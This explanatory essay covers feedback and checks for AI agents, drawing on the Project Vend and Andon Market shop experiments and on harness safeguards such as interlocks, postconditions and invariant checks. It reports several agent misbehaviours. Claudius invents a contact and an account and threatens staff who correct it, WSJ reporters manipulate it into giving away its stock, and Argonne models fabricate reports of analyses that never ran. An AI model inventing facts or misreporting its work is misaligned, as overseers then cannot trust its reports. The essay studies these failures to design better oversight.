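After the PocketOS deletion, people had to work out from payment records and emails who had booked a car. Other agents run shops and cafés but depend on staff for everything outside the computer. The staff stock the shelves, open parcels and report back in messages.

People can give an agent information that no sensor would provide. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Like the experts who told Claude about foam, the staff supplied a fact the agent had not considered.

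People also leave things out. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a magazine interview with a clerk at another Andon Labs business. He sometimes ignores the agent's requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor. An agent that takes silence to mean "done" will then be wrong. Sometimes the person doesn't have the answer. When a reporter from NBC News (2026) tried to buy a candle there by phone, the agent asked which one, but the candle had no label.

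Unlike a sensor, a person may also gain from a false report. In an invented example, one parcel in twenty goes missing, and every customer whose parcel is missing complains. If a complaint brings only an apology, 1 percent of the other customers complain too. The probability that a complaint is true is then

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.84

If the agent refunds everyone who complains, and 20 percent of customers without a real problem start to complain, the probability that a complaint is genuine falls to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20), or about 0.21. The agent's refunds have changed O, the chance of each report given the true state, whereas trusting a flow meter doesn't make it less accurate.

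### A shop in an office fridge

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. In the first phase, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and nicknamed the agent Claudius. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could also email wholesalers and ask people to restock the fridge. Anthropic's list of the agent's tools includes no camera, so Claudius depended on messages and records to know what was in the shop.

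Some of that information was false by design. The email tool couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

The shop lost money, most steeply after the agent bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. The table lists some of the agent's errors, with a judgement of whether better feedback would have prevented them.

| Error | What the agent had to go on | Would better feedback have prevented it? |
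|---|---|---|
| Sold metal cubes below cost | It quoted prices without doing any research | Probably, if the cost had been in view |
| Told customers to pay into an account it had invented | Nothing | Not at first, but a check for missing payments could have exposed it |
| Passed up $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online | The customer's offer | No |
| Charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge with free cans | A customer pointed this out | No |
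| Gave a 25 percent discount to Anthropic staff, who were nearly all its customers | A customer pointed this out | No |

In the last case, the agent agreed with the customer and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic says learning and memory were substantial problems in this phase, and suspects that training the model to be helpful made it grant requests too readily.

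Corrections had even less effect during an episode that began on 31 March 2025. The agent referred to a conversation with "Sarah" at Andon Labs about restocking, but no such person worked there. When an employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service, and later claimed to have visited the cartoon Simpsons' home address to sign a contract. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

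The episode ended after the agent wrote in its notes that security had told it about an April Fool's joke, in a meeting that never took place. Several true reports had not ended it. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the confusion, but mentions that the agent had discovered some of the deception in the set-up, such as Slack messages presented as email. More accurate tools might not have helped, though, because the agent was rejecting accurate messages.

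### Better records and the same eagerness to please

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the company switched to Claude Sonnet 4, and later 4.5, for the second phase. The stock system now always showed what the agent had paid for each item, and a customer database tracked orders and deliveries. The agent could check prices in a web browser and create payment links, which let it collect the money before ordering instead of relying on a customer's promise to pay. The prompt also made the agent check prices and delivery times before it answered a request, which Anthropic counts among the changes that helped most.

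Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. But IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the new model, instructions, tools and roles were introduced together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Anthropic adds that its staff had begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals, which would have helped even an unchanged agent.

One of the new roles went to a second agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Seymour approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic attributes this to the two agents sharing an underlying model and therefore many of the same blind spots, which would make Seymour's approval a poor independent check.

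Different measures would have prevented the remaining errors. Counting the votes would have prevented one that arose during a vote on the chief executive's name. An employee claimed that a whole part of the organisation had backed one suggestion, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. It ended up announcing that a member of staff had been elected to run the business.

An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The agents needed to know the law beforehand. Better feedback would not have helped, because any consequence would have come after they had signed.

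Another employee reported seeing people take items without paying. A camera could have confirmed the thefts, but the agent's response would still have been poor. It proposed messaging the unknown thieves and offered the employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

Anthropic then handed the shop to reporters at *The Wall Street Journal*, who tried the first and second set-ups in their newsroom. They used false claims to get free goods and, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, manipulated the agent until it had given away its entire stock. Saporiti, in *Andon Market, the shop run by an artificial intelligence*, calls the shop the "socialist" vending machine.

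An exact count of the cans would have made no difference, because the agent had agreed to give them away. It needed a way to check a claim with somebody other than the person making it, or a rule that held whatever anyone claimed. A minimum price that the agent couldn't change would be enough for the snacks, but it would also stop the agent from selling off old stock cheaply.

### Andon Market

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop on a three-year lease. In its launch post, quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*, the company wrote of AI models that "running vending machines is too easy for them now". The shop's manager is Luna, an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the summer. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna received $100,000, a company card and internet access, and was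 told to make a profit. Luna observes the shop through security cameras and communicates by email and phone.

Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired people to do the physical work. Andon Labs formally employs them, with guaranteed pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on the agent alone (Fortune, 2026).

Some of Luna's early mistakes were in scheduling people. Moneywise reports that Luna failed to schedule staff for the second day, and also booked an Andon Labs employee for an early Sunday shift when that person wasn't due to work. The schedule showed the second day's missing staff a day ahead, while a camera could show the empty shop only after it should have opened.

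Luna also bought too much of some things. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes the excess candles, and The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* also reports misprinted mugs and $700 worth of prints of Luna's own art.

The cameras have caused a different kind of error. In photographs of the floor, Luna repeatedly mistakes a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asks a clerk to remove it. The clerk knows what it is, but either nobody has told Luna or the correction hasn't lasted, as happened with the correction about discounts in the office shop.

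In the best-known case, Luna had the policy, the attendance record and the authority to discipline an employee, but it needed people to prompt it. The employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to Goryachev, Luna's own policy called for a written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, but Luna lost track of the policy for months. Eventually, Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), from LobsterBlog, a newsletter apparently written by an AI agent, relays a *TIME* report that Luna first recommended a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after a manager at Andon Labs made clear that this was the desired outcome. People then carried out the dismissal.

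Accounts differ on whether Luna had given any warnings before that. Stan reports months of warnings and extra training, while Goryachev writes that Luna gave no warning. LobsterBlog, citing Andon Labs' own research, also reports no warnings and says that Luna answered 27 late arrivals with "no worries".

The same newsletter describes an employee who asked to work every day in May to save for a car. Luna agreed, which broke California labour law. The employee was the person closest to the mistake but wanted the shifts, and so was unlikely to report it.

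### One number for many decisions

Money is harder to fake than a message, because a customer can lie to the agent about a vote but can't raise the bank balance by lying. However, profit is slow feedback on the agent's decisions, and it combines many effects.

Suppose an agent runs a shop that sells candles, mugs and prints. On 1 April it changes all three prices. Before rent and wages, the shop made $880 in March and makes $770 in April. The table shows two of the many ways this could have happened.

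| Product | March | April, case A | April, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candles (cost $10, price raised from $20 to $24) | 40 sold, $400 | 25 sold, $350 | 35 sold, $490 |
| Mugs (cost $6, price cut from $12 to $10) | 30 sold, $180 | 50 sold, $200 | 45 sold, $180 |
| Prints (cost $15, price raised from $30 to $35) | 20 sold, $300 | 11 sold, $220 | 5 sold, $100 |
| Total profit | $880 | $770 | $770 |

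In case A, the agent should keep the cheaper mugs and reverse the other two changes, which would bring in $900. In case B, it should keep the more expensive candles and return to the old price for prints, which would bring in $970. An agent given only the total can't tell the two cases apart. It might reverse all its changes and return to $880 without learning that one of them had worked.

With e for the effect of each price change, the monthly figure gives one equation:

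e_candles + e_mugs + e_prints + u = −110

Here u stands for everything else that differed between the months, such as rain or a clerk who came late. The agent could change one price a month, but that would take at least three months, and u would still differ each month. Sales figures for each product are much more useful because they separate the three effects at once. This only works if customers put off by the price of the candles don't buy prints instead.

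The agent's cash balance reflects the result of a purchase even later. It falls on the day the agent pays for a box of candles and rises only when somebody buys them. For months, the agent can't tell from the balance whether unsold candles will sell at Christmas or never sell. Evaluators face a similar delay in training when they score an agent's work before its consequences are known.

An agent can also guess the wrong cause for an accurate figure. ZenML's *Long-Running Autonomous Agent Evaluation in Simulated and Real-World Business Environments* describes an agent in a simulated vending business that couldn't stop a daily rental charge. The charge was correct, but the agent concluded that it was the victim of cybercrime and sent increasingly desperate reports to the FBI.

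Andon Market's balance is just as hard to interpret without knowing whether rent comes out of the budget. According to LobsterBlog, $61,186 of the original $100,000 was left by mid-August. The Hustle reports that the shop was down $62,000, but it seems to have confused the money remaining with the money lost. It also reports that rent was $7,500 a month. If the rent comes out of the budget, five months of it would account for $37,500 of the $38,814 spent, and sales would have covered nearly all the other expenses. If Andon Labs pays the rent separately, the loss came from the rest of the business.

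In September, a reporter quoted by Slashdot found the shop empty on a sunny afternoon, with about $60,000 left and revenue far below the cost of running the model. The latest figure is $26,247.21, which appears without a label on the shop's screen in a photograph from KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), published on 2 December. The screen lists the model as Claude Fable 5.2. If the figure is the remaining cash, the shop has lost more than half of its September balance in under three months, but it could also be a sales total.

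### What one shop can establish

Backlund, one of Andon Labs' founders, told Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* that the company wants to understand how models behave in situations it expects to become common. A single trial can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test. Few people would have designed a benchmark in which an agent promises to deliver snacks while wearing a blazer. One case proves that this can happen, but isn't enough to estimate how often it would happen in a hundred such shops.

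The trial had no comparison shop with a human manager and the same stock, so it can't isolate the cause of Andon Market's results. A new gift shop can lose money under any manager. The model also changed during the trial, so even a sudden profit in December would be hard to attribute to Luna's experience.

Publicity affects the results too. Visitors who come to see an AI manager may buy a souvenir they would otherwise ignore, or try to trick it. Anthropic's staff tried to trick theirs for months, so their shop was probably a harsher test than an ordinary office would have been. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in Andon Market beyond marketing its owner. Andon Labs does have a product to sell. In September it announced Pion, a platform for letting agents run companies.

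Headlines tend to leave out human help. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) attributes the dismissal to the agent. But Pirate Wires (2026) quotes Andon Labs' statement that Luna "needed a nudge from us", and Luna left the conversation with the employee to a person. The clerk quoted by Slashdot described his job as almost like running the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. If staff quietly fix mistakes before they affect customers or the accounts, the shop's results overstate what the agent could do without their help.

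## Which checks tie an agent's reports to physical outcomes?

The staff at Andon Market could see the shelves and correct the agent's mistakes. When an agent runs a pump overnight with no staff present, engineers have to build the checks into the system. These checks can happen before a command runs, at the equipment, after the command, or when someone reviews the finished work.

### Before the command

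The check that uses the fewest resources examines a command without running it. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) presents one for shell commands, the typed instructions agents use to operate a computer. It tests whether the command is well formed, whether the computer has the program it calls, and whether that program's help text lists each option the command uses. Across 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8 percent of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the valid ones. It usually took less than three thousandths of a second.

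All the false alarms came from the third test, because the checker sometimes failed to find a real option in the help text. When it stopped checking the most ambiguous kind of option, false alarms fell to 7 percent. Detection stayed the same, but only because none of the planted errors involved that kind. A harness could block commands that fail either of the first two tests and only warn the agent about those that fail the third.

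A valid command can still act on the wrong target. Althoubi tested this with 640 edits to program files. When a file had shifted by one line since the agent read it, edits that identified their target by line number silently corrupted 99.1 percent of the files. Edits that quoted the exact text to be replaced either changed the right place or failed with an error.

A stricter method, which refuses an edit if the match is ambiguous, made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials, but it also refused many good edits. On altered files, it applied 51 percent of single edits correctly, while a looser method applied 98 percent but put about 2 percent in the wrong place.

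Laboratory commands can have the same weakness. The command "dispense 5 ml into position 3" puts the liquid into whatever container is there, even if it is the wrong one. If the command instead specifies the flask with barcode A17, the driver can reject the command when its scanner reads a different barcode.

Althoubi planted all the errors, so the detection rate may not hold for the mistakes agents actually make. Only 51 of the commands and edits came from a language model, and all of them were valid. The check also doesn't test whether a valid command is a good idea, so a well-formed request to delete the wrong volume, as at PocketOS, would pass.

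### Rehearsing the command

A *digital twin* is a simulation that regular readings from the real plant keep up to date. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) describes a twin that shows an agent the plant's current state and gives it a set of functions for acting on the plant. An agent can try a command on the twin first and send it to the plant only if the predicted result is acceptable.

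Xia lists the need for precise digital models as a limitation and still expects people to step in when safety is at stake. A digital twin that calculates flow from a pump's motor turns will show 40 ml a minute even when the line is blocked, so a rehearsal on it would not reveal the blockage.

Some useful rehearsals need no model of the physics. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, let an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 write its own scripts for an experiment with trapped ions at Duke University. Each script goes through these steps before it reaches the equipment:

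1. A program rejects scripts that contain forbidden kinds of code.
2. A simulation runs the script with software stand-ins for the devices and lists every operation it would perform.
3. A filter compares each frequency, voltage and pulse with limits that the operator has set for that device.
4. If everything is within limits, the filter approves that exact script. It blocks a script that exceeds a limit, and refers one that uses an unlisted device to a person.

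Operations that could cause irreversible damage always require a person's approval. The agent has no access to the oven that supplies the atoms.

The rehearsal follows only one path through a script. Its simulated light detector always returns zero, so if a script raises a voltage after detecting light, the simulation never reaches the higher voltage. Trying every path soon becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no measurements allow 1,024 paths. The first step therefore rejects scripts that visibly depend on a measurement, although Wang and colleagues accept that less obvious ones may get through. The filter also stores its approvals, so an operator who tightens a limit has to cancel the old ones by hand.

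A rehearsal also must not move anything by accident. The self-driving laboratory in *La Agente Óptima* (2026) has a dry-run mode in which the software rejects every experiment that isn't a simulation.

### Limits at the equipment

An *interlock* is a safeguard in the equipment or its driver that blocks a dangerous command no matter who sends it. *Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes a control platform for synchrotron beamlines, the stations where scientists use intense X-rays from a particle accelerator. An agent in the platform can move motors and start scans, but it has to ask the operator before a large move. To prevent damage or injury, the platform relies on the motor controllers, which have their own limits and stops, and on separate hardware systems that control radiation and access, rather than on the agent or its questions to the operator.

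Agents break fewer safety rules when code enforces the rules than when they appear only in the agent's instructions. *APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested four models at Argonne National Laboratory on 50 scenarios designed to produce unsafe motor commands. When the safety rules were only in the prompt, 15 of the 200 trials produced a violation, including nine excessively large moves. When the motor server enforced the rules, none did. That second result is unsurprising, because the scenarios targeted the same limits that the code enforced, and the motors were simulated. The 15 violations are more informative, because they show that models don't reliably follow such rules when nothing enforces them.

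The test at Carnegie Mellon University used real instruments. According to noze, the researchers induced six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy plate reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved.

Six cases prove little, as noze also notes. If the system missed 39 percent of faults like these, it would still have about a 5 percent chance of blocking all six (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). That calculation assumes the six were a random sample of the faults that occur in practice, but the researchers chose them. All six were also detectable before anything moved, unlike the foam at Genentech, which formed when the machine handled the liquid.

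An interlock doesn't stop a permitted command that is wrong for the task. During a beamline session, a scientist asked Lightfall's agent to build a control panel, and the agent linked one control to the wrong motor without mentioning any doubt. The scientist noticed and corrected the error. A motion limit would have allowed the wrong motor to move anywhere within its normal range.

Someone also has to set the limits correctly. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a common driver, such as the Model Hardware Standard's, can't determine accurate limits on its own. If a technician enters 50 milliamperes instead of 5, the driver will enforce 50. Limits that are too strict also cause problems, as when the microscope agent could not raise the voltage of its jammed motor.

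### After a dispensing command times out

After a command runs, the harness can check the command's *postcondition*, a statement about the world that must be true if the action worked. The method of Mansoor and colleagues applies this check when a tool's reply is ambiguous. The check reads the state without changing it and returns true, false or unknown.

Suppose an agent sends the command "dispense 5 ml" to a water pump, and the call times out. The receiving flask stands on a balance, so the postcondition is that the flask has become 5 grams heavier. The harness waits briefly and then reads the balance.

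| What the harness finds | Answer | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 g heavier, and steady | True | Report the dose as delivered |
| No heavier, and the pump confirms that no command is pending | False | Send the command again with the same idempotency key |
| Still changing, or no reading | Unknown | Wait longer and read again |

"Unknown" must not trigger a retry, because the dose may already be in the flask or on its way there, and waiting usually adds only a few seconds. The second row needs the pump's confirmation because an unchanged reading doesn't rule out a delayed command, as in Li's experiments.

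Physical doses also need a fourth case, for partial delivery. If the flask is only 3 grams heavier after a 5 ml command, the postcondition is false, but repeating the command would bring the total to 8 ml. The agent should request only the missing 2 ml. If the agent still doesn't know whether the postcondition is true after the last permitted attempt, the published algorithm returns "failure". For a pump, it would be safer to stop and ask someone to look at the flask.

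Mansoor and colleagues tested the method in a simulator with two office tasks, activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. They ran each combination of task, method and fault level 25 times. At the highest fault level, agents that retried without checking caused duplicates in 72 percent of the account runs and 76 percent of the invoice runs. Agents that used the method caused duplicates in 20 percent of the runs for each task.

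Checking seems to have mattered more than retrying. In a separate comparison, agents that checked but never retried completed about 80 percent of their tasks, while those that also retried when a check returned "false" completed about 72 percent. The sample is too small to show that retrying did harm, but the result suggests that a harness could stop and report an uncertain action without completing many fewer tasks.

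A postcondition checks only what its author included. The account task called for exactly one welcome message, but the postcondition in the paper tests only the account's status and activation time. This may be why all the runs at the highest fault level counted as successes, although a fifth of them contained duplicates. The method also fails if the check reads an outdated state.

Sometimes a check must establish whether a command ran at all. At Argonne, the service that connects the agent to its model could drop a tool call without reporting it. Tripathi and colleagues found that models then wrote complete reports, with tables and file sizes, of analyses that had never taken place. Their harness now rejects an answer if the model wrote a tool call but no tool ran. After repeated failures, the harness reports that nothing was executed.

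This guard shows that a program ran, but not that its result is meaningful. For example, some curve-fitting programs can report success while returning almost the same value they started from. The harness in the microscope study came closer to checking the physical outcome by linking a measurement to every change.

### Results that have to agree

A harness can often detect a false result without knowing the true one, by checking whether several results are consistent with each other. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) applies this idea in SilentGuard, which protects agents that query online databases. These databases may ignore part of a request and still return a success code. Of 15 public research databases and similar services, 11 did this for at least one plausible mistake.

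Suppose an agent asks how many tumour samples passed quality control. With N for the number the database returns, a correct database must satisfy

N(tumour and passed) + N(tumour and not passed) = N(tumour)

If a database holds 120 tumour samples and 90 passed the quality filter, a query for those that did not pass should return 30. A database that ignores the filter returns 120 for both queries, so the results add up to 240 instead of 120. SilentGuard sends the extra queries itself and repeats a failed check once. If the check fails again, it withholds the number from the agent.

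Withholding the number turned out to be essential. The table gives averages for seven open models, in percent.

| What the agent received after a failed check | Wrong answers when the database was faulty | Correct answers when it worked |
|---|---|---|
| The number (no check) | 74.0 | 84.9 |
| The number and a warning | 70.1 | 86.3 |
| The number, a warning and permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2 | 83.5 |
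| No number (SilentGuard) | 1.7 | 84.9 |

When given only a warning, most agents still reported the number. Three newer models, all versions of GPT-5.6, gave wrong answers in 70.2 percent of faulty cases without a check and in 0.5 percent with SilentGuard.

SilentGuard mostly avoids wrong answers by giving no answer. When the database was faulty, correct answers also fell, from 16.4 to 2.4 percent. Dip and colleagues tried letting the harness repair the numbers, but on new kinds of fault it marked 49 wrong repairs as verified. Without repairs, wrong answers on those faults fell from 61.1 to 24.5 percent. They didn't fall further because some of the faults kept the sums consistent.

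On real databases, a related check changes a filter's value and tests whether the count changes. It caught 26 of 28 misnamed filters that the databases had ignored. The sum check raised no false alarms on 49 correct answers. Of 84 operations documented by 13 public services, 61 allow at least one exact check of this kind. Those 61 include none of the five operations that change data, but the tally left out the obvious test of reading the data back after a change.

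Laboratories can use conservation of mass in a similar way. If the supply bottle and the flask both stand on balances, the bottle's loss should equal the flask's gain, within the precision of the balances. If the bottle loses 5 grams and the flask gains 4, a gram has gone somewhere else, perhaps onto the bench. The check would detect this loss, which a flow meter in the line might miss. But if both balances read 10 percent low, a 5-gram transfer appears as a 4.5-gram loss and a 4.5-gram gain, so the check doesn't detect the error.

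### Agents that review their own work

Most agents already check their work before they finish. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how well ten agents do this on a benchmark of command-line tasks. They used language models to find when each agent first had a complete solution. They then rebuilt that state in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official tests on it to compare the agent's own check with the correct verdict.

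The agents checked their solutions 99.5 percent of the time. When a check reported an error, there was one 92.7 percent of the time. But the checks detected only 61.4 percent of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired just under half of the errors they detected. When a check reported no error, the solution was correct only 51.5 percent of the time.

By the belief update, these averages imply that about 31 percent of first solutions were correct. Passing the agent's own check raised the probability that a solution was correct to about 52 percent. A separate test that was right 95 percent of the time would have raised it to about 90 percent.

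Self-checking is still worthwhile. The share of correct solutions rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first solution and the last. Luo and colleagues also trained three smaller models on examples in which a stronger model checked and repaired their work, which raised the smaller models' success rates by 10 to 17 points.

Better training can't supply a missing measurement, however. An agent that has misread a task will probably test its work against the same misreading, and an agent that controls a pump can only review the readings it has. A reviewer of physical work needs a measurement taken at the time or a sample to measure now, because nobody can recreate the earlier contents of a flask the way Luo and colleagues could rebuild the state of a computer and test it again.

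This is a reason to give the evaluator its own instrument, such as a second balance that sends its readings straight to the evaluator. QuEra similarly used an instrument the agent could not influence to compare the agent's laser settings with a specialist's. If an agent might gain by altering its report, a separate instrument also makes an inspection more likely to reveal the alteration.

### Two checks on one sensor

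Any of these checks will repeat an earlier check's mistake if it relies on the same faulty sensor. In the twenty-step calculation, for example, rereading the count of motor turns caught no errors.

Partial dependence is more common and easier to overlook. Suppose that each of two checks misses 10 percent of failures. If they err independently, both miss only 1 percent. Now suppose that both rely on the same calibration, and that in 4 percent of failures an error in it misleads them both. In the remaining 96 percent, each check misses one failure in 16 by itself, so its overall rate is still 10 percent. The chance that both miss a failure is

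0.04 + 0.96 × (1/16)² ≈ 0.044

This is more than four times the rate for independent checks. Adding ten more checks with the same calibration would not bring it below 4 percent.

Two checks are more independent if they measure different things, such as weight and flow, and if their readings reach the evaluator by different routes. Having two models read the same log adds little independence. Even a balance and a flow meter can both be wrong if a technician calibrated them with the same faulty reference, so a laboratory has to check how its instruments were set up as well as how many it has.

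### When a check costs more than it saves

The main objection to adding checks is that they cause delay, expense and new side effects. False alarms also add up. If a check wrongly stops 7 percent of valid commands, independently each time, a run of 20 valid commands has a 77 percent chance of at least one needless stop. Checks that require approval can hold up work all night, as happened at QuEra.

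Some checks change what they are meant to protect. To weigh a flask, a robotic arm may have to carry it to a balance, and it could spill the contents on the way. When Dip and colleagues tried a crude check that sent every call twice, it repeated bookings, payments or messages an average of 2.36 times per run.

A sensible answer is to match the checks to the action. The earlier condition for waiting, p × H > C, needs one more factor here: d, the share of failures that the check detects. A check is worthwhile if

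p × d × H > C

with p as the chance that the action fails, H as the loss that detection prevents and C as the cost of the check. Suppose that 5 percent of doses go wrong, that a check detects 90 percent of the errors, and that it costs $1 in robot time. If the loss is $10 worth of replaceable buffer, the check saves 45 cents on average and isn't worth it. If the loss is a patient's last sample, valued at $5,000, it saves $225.

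H also depends on when the check happens. If the last sample goes into the wrong flask, weighing the flask afterwards won't recover the sample, though it may prevent a false result. For irreversible actions, most of the effort should therefore go into checks before the command is sent. As a starting point, Tripathi and colleagues label each task in their benchmark with the consequence of a mistake: nothing, wasted computing, lost beam time or damaged equipment. The table applies the same idea to a laboratory with a pump.

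| Action | Can the agent undo it? | Suitable checks |
|---|---|---|
| Set the pump's rate while the line leads to waste | Yes | A flow reading afterwards |
| Dispense a replaceable buffer | No, but it can start a new flask | A barcode before, and a weight if an error would spoil later work |
| Dispense a patient's last sample | No | A barcode, a rehearsal and a person's approval before, and a weight afterwards |
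| Move a robotic arm near people | Not if it hits someone | Interlocks that work without the agent, whatever else is in place |

The right row for a command depends on the physical setup as well as the command's name. "Set the rate to 40" belongs in the first row while the line leads to waste, but in the third if someone has since moved the line to the patient's sample. The harness needs a reading or a person to establish where the line goes before it can choose the right checks.
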